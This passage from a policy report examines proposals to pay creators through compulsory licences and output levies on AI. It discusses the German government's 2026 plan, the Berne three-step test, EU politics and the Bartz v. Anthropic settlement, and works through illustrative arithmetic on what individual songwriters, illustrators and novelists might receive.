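The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* also proposes using market access as leverage. The UK government would make a compulsory licence a condition of taking part in the country's AI market. A trust would protect creators' interests, and developers would have to disclose their training data and submit to audits.

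### Paying for outputs

In *Win-Win*, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, argues for removing copyright obstacles to AI training and paying authors another way. He favours a levy on AI systems that can replace human works. A charge on training in Europe would give developers a reason to train elsewhere, while a charge on outputs would apply to everyone who sells to Europeans, wherever they train. Collecting societies could pay the money directly to authors or use some of it for social and cultural funds.

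An output levy is also suited to compensating creators for work they lose to AI, a harm that copyright mostly doesn't cover. A card company that generates its fox pictures with AI may stop commissioning its illustrator, even if none of the pictures resembles hers. But the people who lose work are not necessarily those whose works trained the model. Whoever designs a levy based on lost work would have to choose which group to compensate, or pay both from the same pool.

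The German government adopted a version of this idea in its reply to the European Commission's 2026 copyright consultation. The news agency dpa reported on the reply on 27 November, but the government had not published it by the following day (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). Providers of generative AI services would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works, and collecting societies would distribute the money. In music, this would cover services such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*).

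Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the plan on 9 November. She wants the payment to apply even when no work is recognisable in the output. Songwriters would then not have to prove that a model was trained on their songs, which they can usually do only if the output contains a recognisable copy. She also wants to avoid disputes over foreign law. She noted that in GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court had applied American law to training in the United States. EU law would govern generation in the EU wherever the model was trained.

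Only rightholders who leave their works available for training would share in the money. Those who opt out could still negotiate their own licences, as Universal and Warner have done in music. The government also wants to make opting out easier and to let rightholders check that developers comply. Any provider selling a model in the EU would have to prove that it respected EU copyright law.

This design gives small rightholders a reason not to opt out, but its treatment of earlier training looks unfair. If the illustrator opts out in 2028, she apparently loses her share of the payments for outputs from models trained on her drawings years earlier. It is also unclear whether she would have to actively release her drawings or whether silence would be enough. If she had to act, the scheme would not reach most of the people it is meant to help.

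| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays, and on what basis | Can a creator refuse training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and Iaia | Commercial training | Developers, at a rate still to be set | Only on limited moral grounds |
| India's working paper | Training, once the product earns revenue | Developers, as a share of revenue | No |
| Open Future | Commercial access to a model in the EU | Suppliers, as a share of EU revenue | Only by restricting access to the work |
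| Senftleben | AI systems that can replace human works | Providers and possibly users, through a levy | No |
| German government | Generation of competing content in the EU | Service providers, on a basis not yet known | Yes, but she loses the payment |

### Is the veto worth keeping?

Many creators object to being paid for something they would have refused. An illustrator who believes image generators are destroying her profession may regard a yearly payment from the companies behind them as an insult. In its *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the German parliament, Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, asks for opt-in as the rule. It also wants payment for outputs, but as a supplement to licensing.

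Supporters of a levy reply that the existing veto is worth little to most individuals, who rarely know about it, and that only a law can bind companies unwilling to sign a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a Dutch language model that uses only licensed material. It concludes that the project has in effect built a levy by contract, but without the large commercial developers whose revenue would make such a system worthwhile.

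That reply is convincing about money, but it does not address moral objections. Geiger's limited exception would help an author if a developer used her work for racist propaganda, for example, but not if she opposed generative AI altogether. The German plan accommodates her objection better because she can still opt out, but she would have to find opt-out tools that work and give up the payment.

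### The three-step test

A law that replaces permission with payment has to comply with international copyright treaties. The Berne Convention specifically allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording music. It has no such provision for AI training, so a compulsory licence for training would have to pass the general three-step test.

The first step confines exceptions to special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel said this means an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope and reach. It found that an American rule failed because it let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. Open Future's plan would cover most of the open web and every commercial model trained on it, which is hard to call narrow. Its defenders could answer that the plan permits only one use, training, and excludes paywalled works and retrieval.

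Under the second step, an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The official report of the 1967 conference that wrote the test into the Berne Convention uses photocopying as an example. If the copying conflicts with normal exploitation, it is not allowed at all. Payment becomes relevant only at the third step. On this reading, a levy could not make a scheme lawful if it took away a market in which rightholders normally sell licences.

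Some scholars read the three-step test more flexibly. A 2008 declaration that Geiger helped to draft argues for assessing the steps together and gives weight to adequate compensation when judging normal exploitation. Advocate General Szpunar provisionally takes the view that the test does not require a narrower mining exception, even though a licensing market exists. This also helps supporters of a levy, because if an unpaid exception with an opt-out can pass the test, payment should make passing easier. But he was assessing a rule that lets rightholders refuse, and Open Future would remove that right for open content.

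Open Future's argument that licensing cannot reach most of the content used in training is weaker where a licensing market already exists. It holds for hobby photographs and forum posts, but less so for a free news site that pays for its journalism with advertising, has reserved its rights and sells training licences. The plan would take away that site's market for training licences merely because it has no paywall. The German opt-out would let the site keep selling them.

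The third step prohibits unreasonable prejudice to the rightholder's legitimate interests. Under the 1967 report, fairly extensive copying by industrial companies may pass this step if the law provides equitable remuneration. A levy would have the same effect if the money reached the right people and the rate were substantial, since a token payment would do little to reduce the prejudice.

The test is a smaller obstacle to an output payment that leaves the right to refuse training intact. Copyright does not normally let an author forbid a picture that copies none of her work, so paying her for it takes no right away. But a charge so loosely connected to copyright looks more like a tax. Opponents would have a reason to argue that it is one, because EU tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, whereas copyright laws can pass by qualified majority.

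The Court of Justice's May 2026 judgment on press publishers also makes it harder, mainly for national governments, to replace a right to refuse with compensation. The EU legislature could still amend the directive, as long as the new rule complied with the treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Costs for developers

A levy's effect on small companies depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a start-up earns €2 million a year in the EU from a model trained on 5 million works. Under a hypothetical fee of €1 per work, it would owe €5 million, more than twice its revenue. Under a hypothetical levy of 3% of revenue, it would owe €60,000, while a company with €2 billion of EU revenue would owe €60 million. Even a percentage levy can hurt a start-up that is still making losses.

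Companies could also pay more than once. If the law charged for both access and outputs, the Berlin card company would probably pay a higher price for the model and then a levy on its pictures. Under the German plan, a provider would owe the output payment and need licences for works whose owners had opted out. A law could let companies deduct one payment from the other, but only if they kept good records.

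The German government itself warns that new rules could make base models (general models on which other products are built) more expensive or harder to obtain. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the cost on to customers and asks what would count as competing content. Advertising texts and pictures clearly compete with human work, but computer code and lists of software tests are much less obvious cases. The answer would determine whether the charge falls mainly on marketing departments or also on programmers.

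The Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye argues that base models do not replace human works and that society has a strong interest in keeping them open. This is a good reason to place the charge on services built on a model rather than on the model itself. Open Future accepts part of the argument by exempting research and the release of models under open-source licences. A company that later sold access to such a model would have to pay.

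Payment may also serve developers' own interests. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, a German article on a basic remuneration for AI, argues that models need new human works to reflect current events and new forms of expression. Without them, systems would keep recombining the same works, and their outputs would become flatter and worse. But every developer gains from new works whether or not it helps pay for them, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A compulsory levy, unlike voluntary donations, solves that problem.

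### Firms, authors and people who share freely

Paying "rightholders" may do little for authors. Drexl warns that licensing exclusive rights does not alone guarantee creators fair pay, and that publishers increasingly use AI in ways that harm creators. He wants payments to benefit authors rather than the copyright industries. The *Reprobel* dispute showed that a law can lead to conflict when it is vague about who gets the money.

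EU law already has a model for a more precise rule. An author who transfers her right to rent out recordings or films of her work keeps a claim to equitable remuneration that she cannot waive. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors and performers follows the same principle. Published accounts of the German position refer only to rightholders and mention no reserved share. If the illustrator's publisher opted her picture book out to sell an AI licence, she might therefore lose the statutory payment and receive nothing from the deal.

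Collecting societies have a financial interest in these schemes because they deduct administrative costs from the money they handle. Robert Staats, an executive at VG Wort, outlined a payment for outputs in November 2025, stressing that this was his personal opinion. GEMA told the German parliament's culture committee in February 2026 that a remuneration model must include outputs. Cornelißen notes that Hubig's wording is close to these proposals but finds no proof that the government took the idea from the societies. The societies' interest is a good reason to supervise their costs independently, though it does not make the idea wrong.

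Much training material comes from people who never expected payment, such as Wikipedia editors and people who answer questions on forums. Bot Populi criticises India's plan because collecting societies would pay only registered rightholders, so none of the money would go to the wider information commons. A model might learn more from an encyclopaedia than from a forgotten novel, but only the novelist would be paid.

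Open Future's fixed share for libraries and open knowledge projects is a partial answer, with a precedent in private copying. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that Austria could give half of its private copying levy to social and cultural institutions if they benefited the people entitled to compensation. Funding institutions that serve everyone would go further than that ruling. Professional authors may also object to money for their books going to museums that did not write them. But dividing the money among millions of volunteers would cost more than most of the payments were worth, and the volunteers would probably prefer a grant to the project they chose to help.

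### The politics in 2026

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, with 460 votes in favour. According to passages quoted in the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), Parliament considers current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and wants an additional legal framework with "a functioning licensing market that restores the bargaining power of rights holders". This wording suggests licensing more than a levy. IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026) lists fair remuneration and an opt-out register among the proposals in the report that preceded the vote. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to legislate.

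Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain put the subject on the agenda of a meeting of EU culture ministers. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* reports that the ministers discussed it on 12 May. That headline goes further than the note the eight states submitted, in which they asked only for a thorough assessment of EU copyright law and an exchange of views.

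The Commission had meanwhile received 432 replies to its request for evidence on the 2019 directive, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright*. It ran a second, targeted consultation from 29 September to 3 November. The Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists four subjects: AI, online piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research. The headings of its *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* indicate that the AI questions covered licensing, enforcement and imitations of performers.

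Reports differ on how many countries then joined Germany in asking for a new law. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) counted Germany and ten others on 17 November. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) cites the German culture minister's office for a total of fifteen, including Germany, by the ministers' meeting on 20 November. Austria, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were among them. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) still gave the total as thirteen on 3 December. Fifteen is the best-supported figure because it comes from the government that organised the appeal and matches reports from the day of the meeting.

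The fifteen states asked the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible and to ensure that creators and rightholders receive appropriate payment. Hesse (2026) adds in *KI und Urheberrecht* that AI companies should keep lawful access to protected works, and that the appeal creates no duties for them. Joining the appeal did not commit the other fourteen governments to the output payment that Hubig had outlined earlier that month.

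On 1 December a committee of the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on AI in the cultural and creative sectors by 21 votes with three abstentions. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* that the committee wants human creativity to come first. The Commission is due to present its strategy for those sectors in the first quarter of 2027. Its work programme schedules a legislative package that also concerns copyright for the second quarter, and Cornelißen considers it open whether the package will include the German proposal. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the final text.

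## How much money would reach individual creators?

The European proposals do not yet set a rate, so nobody can say exactly what an author would receive. The arithmetic is the same for any scheme that charges a share of revenue, though:

payment = R × r × (1 − c) × s × a

Companies owe the charge at rate r on revenue R. A fraction c of the proceeds covers administration. A creator's works earn a share s of what is left, and she keeps a fraction a of those earnings after co-writers and publishers are paid.

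### What societies collect now

Collecting societies worldwide took in about €15.5 billion in 2025, 11.3% more than the year before, according to CISAC figures that Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*. About 52% of the increase came from including a new member, the American Mechanical Licensing Collective, which existed before but had not been counted. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4%. Streaming and other digital services brought in €6.57 billion for music, and radio and television €3.31 billion.

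Music accounted for €12.59 billion of the €13.97 billion that collecting societies took in during 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. That leaves about €1.4 billion for film, visual art, literature and drama combined. AI payments made through existing societies would therefore reach songwriters more easily than illustrators.

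CISAC says its societies represent more than five million creators, so the 2024 total is at most about €2,800 each. That average includes the publishers' share and the societies' costs, and members receive very different amounts. For example, if the top 5% of members earned 80% of the money, the other 95% would average less than €600.

### Three creators and one levy

Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year from customers in the EU and owe 3% of it, or €300 million. Administration takes 15%, which leaves €255 million. That rate is somewhat higher than ASCAP's 10% because a new scheme has to find people who never joined a collecting society. Music, pictures and books each get a fifth of the remainder, or €51 million, and the rest goes to film, journalism and other material. Within each field, every work earns the same amount.

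| | Songwriter | Illustrator | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for this kind of work | €25.5 million (recordings get the other half) | €51 million | €51 million |
| Works that share it | 10 million songs | 500 million pictures | 5 million books |
| Money per work | €2.55 | €0.102 | €10.20 |
| Works by this creator | 200 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Earnings of those works | €510 | €102 | €81.60 |
| Part she keeps | A quarter | All of it | Half |
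| Yearly payment | €127.50 | €102 | €40.80 |

The songwriter keeps a quarter because her publisher takes half and she wrote each song with one other person. The illustrator has sold none of these pictures, so she keeps everything.

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. The revenue figure is especially hard to determine because Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of larger products, such as search and office software, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of the income from those products counts.

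The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling the revenue, the rate or the creator's share of the pool doubles the payment. The largest errors in the estimate would therefore come from the assumptions that could plausibly be furthest from the truth. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the illustrator.

| Assumption | Range | Her yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative costs | 20% to 10% | €96 to €108 |
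| EU revenue | €2 billion to €50 billion | €20.40 to €510 |
| Rate | 1% to 30% | €34 to €1,020 |
| Pictures that share the money | 5 billion to 50 million | €10.20 to €1,020 |

The number of eligible pictures affects the payment most. If the scheme pays for every image on the web, a professional's share would buy two coffees. If it pays only for pictures that professionals have registered, that share might cover a month's rent in a cheap town, but hobby photographers would get nothing. The rate has the next largest effect. The top of its range is GEMA's opening demand for music generators, which no general chatbot company is likely to accept. Administrative costs, which members of collecting societies often complain about, make little difference by comparison.

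### The Anthropic settlement

The one large payout with published data comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American case over books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 eligible works. Authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, by mid-April.

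The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. The judge thought even the lower sum would be a windfall for the hours they had worked, and awarded $101.6 million.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Expenses, reserve for administration and awards to the lead plaintiffs | $20.9 million |
| Left for rightholders | $1,377.5 million |
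| Per claimed work | $3,127 |
| Author's half, if a publisher takes the other | $1,564 |

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the author Courtney Milan's calculation of the $3,127 figure. Before fees, the fund came to about $3,109 for each eligible work. The $3,127 left after fees is slightly higher because nobody had claimed 41,970 of the works, and the money for those goes to the claimants of the rest.

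Rightholders in the Anthropic copyright settlement receive their awards in two payments. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026. This payment came to $2,203.56 per book, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). The second depends on Anthropic's last $450 million, which the company's stock market listing brought forward, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026).

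For most trade books still under contract, the default is an equal split between author and publisher. Self-published authors and those who have recovered their rights keep the whole sum. Many authors resent the split because publishers did not write the books. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and the blog Writer Beware estimates the publisher's half at about $21 million. One of the blog's readers pointed out that the split still gives authors a larger share than they get in royalties on an ordinary sale.

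A claim rate of 91.3% is unusually high. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part in such settlements. But these works were unusually easy to match to their owners. Each had a book number and a timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, and the administrator obtained contact details from the Authors Guild and more than 170 publishers, among others. For 99.5% of the works, it sent notices that did not bounce. There is no comparable list of contact details for the owners of pictures on the web.

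The same conditions excluded many authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books, some presumably duplicates, but fewer than half a million qualified. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the list. She refused, but owners of unlisted works can still sue.

### Why $3,000 is not the price of a licence

The settlement compensated rightholders for piracy, not for training, which Judge Alsup had already held to be fair use. AP (2026) describes the money as payment for books that Anthropic used to train Claude, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the two pirate collections.

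The law on damages influenced the amount. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work in an ordinary case of wilful infringement. For 482,460 works, the total could range from about $362 million to $72 billion, and even a small chance of the higher figure could frighten a company into paying. A company that negotiates a licence before copying any works doesn't face that risk.

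The authors also gave Anthropic much less than a licence would. They dropped their claims over past copying but kept those over outputs and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some objectors wanted the settlement to include a licensing scheme or credit for sources in Claude's answers, but the judge held that both went beyond its scope.

A real licence could therefore cost much less or much more than $3,000. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy a second-hand copy of a novel and scan it, so permission to train might be worth only a few dollars more than the book. In a country where training requires permission, an author could reasonably ask for more than $3,000 for a licence that covered several future models and their outputs.

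Actual deals are a better but imperfect guide. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI licence and would keep an equal sum itself. Paying $5,000 for each of the 5 million books in the levy example would cost $25 billion, so a price that works for selected titles cannot simply be extended to all of them. In their economics primer, Cooper and colleagues write that large AI companies are signing exclusive agreements with content providers. Part of the fee in such a deal may be for keeping the material from competitors, which a collective licence open to all developers would not do.

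### Four ways to divide the pool

The settlement gave every claimed book the same amount, regardless of sales. A levy could divide the money differently. Suppose three writers share €10,000. A poet has published 90 poems totalling 20,000 words and earns €1,000 a year in royalties. A historian has published four books totalling 600,000 words and earns €9,000 a year. A thriller writer has published six books totalling 380,000 words and earns €90,000 a year.

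| Rule | Poet | Historian | Thriller writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum per work | €9,000 | €400 | €600 |
| By length | €200 | €6,000 | €3,800 |
| By existing royalties | €100 | €900 | €9,000 |

STIM's rule for training fees is payment per work, which is cheap to run and easy to check. But it favours people who make many short pieces, and somebody has to decide whether a poem and a history of Europe both count as one work. It also gives people a reason to add large numbers of works to the pool. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) covers a study of music released in July 2026. If even part of that music were fully machine-made and eligible, payments to its owners would leave less money for songwriters.

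Basing payments on length is sensible for text, since a longer book supplies more material to train on, but it rewards padding. Pictures have no obvious equivalent to length. File size would be a poor measure, because an illustrator would not deserve more for saving the same drawing as a larger file.

Dividing the levy in proportion to existing royalties would favour established names. The rule would cost little to administer because societies already have the figures, and successful authors may lose the most income if machines replace them. A songwriter whose music earns 0.1% of all song royalties would receive €25,500 from the levy's song money before splits, compared with €510 under the equal rule if she had 200 songs. An illustrator who lives on commissions and has never received a royalty would get nothing.

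Estimated influence, the fourth rule, has no row in the table because its result depends on the estimation method. In principle it would favour authors whose work changes what a model can do, such as the only specialist on a rare subject, but existing methods can underpay works with close substitutes or text that a model has learned thoroughly, which could include the most famous books.

Paying an equal sum for each work in the training data, weighted by length for text, looks like the fairest workable option. It would need separate pools of money for different fields, because songs and drawings have no common unit of measurement. The split between fields would then be a political decision, and it would probably be bitterly disputed.

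### Is a small payment worth having?

Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors considered even the Anthropic money small compensation for what they regard as a continuing threat from generative AI. The novelist's €40.80 a year would be unlikely to satisfy them either. A 3% levy with 15% costs would need about €196 billion of annual AI revenue to pay each of the five million creators in CISAC's societies €1,000 a year.

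Small payments can also cost more to deliver than they are worth. The settlement administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 per listed work. That is about 1% of the $3,000 per work, but three times what a book earns in the levy example. Tracing each owner from scratch would be too expensive under a levy. Its administrators would have to rely on societies' existing membership records and hold small sums until they were large enough to transfer.

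Supporters of payment can point out that rightholders claimed most of the listed books, and that only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived in time. Those who claimed evidently thought $1,500 was worth the effort of filling in a form, but they may not have thought it fair, since suing alone is expensive. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits.

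Recognition is a separate argument. A yearly statement listing which of the illustrator's works a developer used would give her information she currently cannot get, even if the payment is €102. A payment from a general fund that names no works would give her only the money.

The argument from bargaining power is stronger because it concerns the whole pool. If five million people each contribute a sum that is trivial for one novelist, the total can pay for audits and lawsuits. GEMA could take OpenAI to court over nine songs partly because it had an institution's resources. In France, the commission that supervises collecting societies recommends in its 2026 annual report that seven of them, including Sacem, jointly set the principles for their first AI licences, according to Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*. If the societies negotiate separately,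 a developer can sign with the cheapest and use that contract as a benchmark for the others.

Individual payments will stay small even with joint bargaining. If it doubled the rate from 3% to 6%, the illustrator would receive €204 instead of €102. She might gain more from terms that no illustrator could negotiate alone but that cost the developer little, such as access to its records or a promise to keep her name attached to her files.
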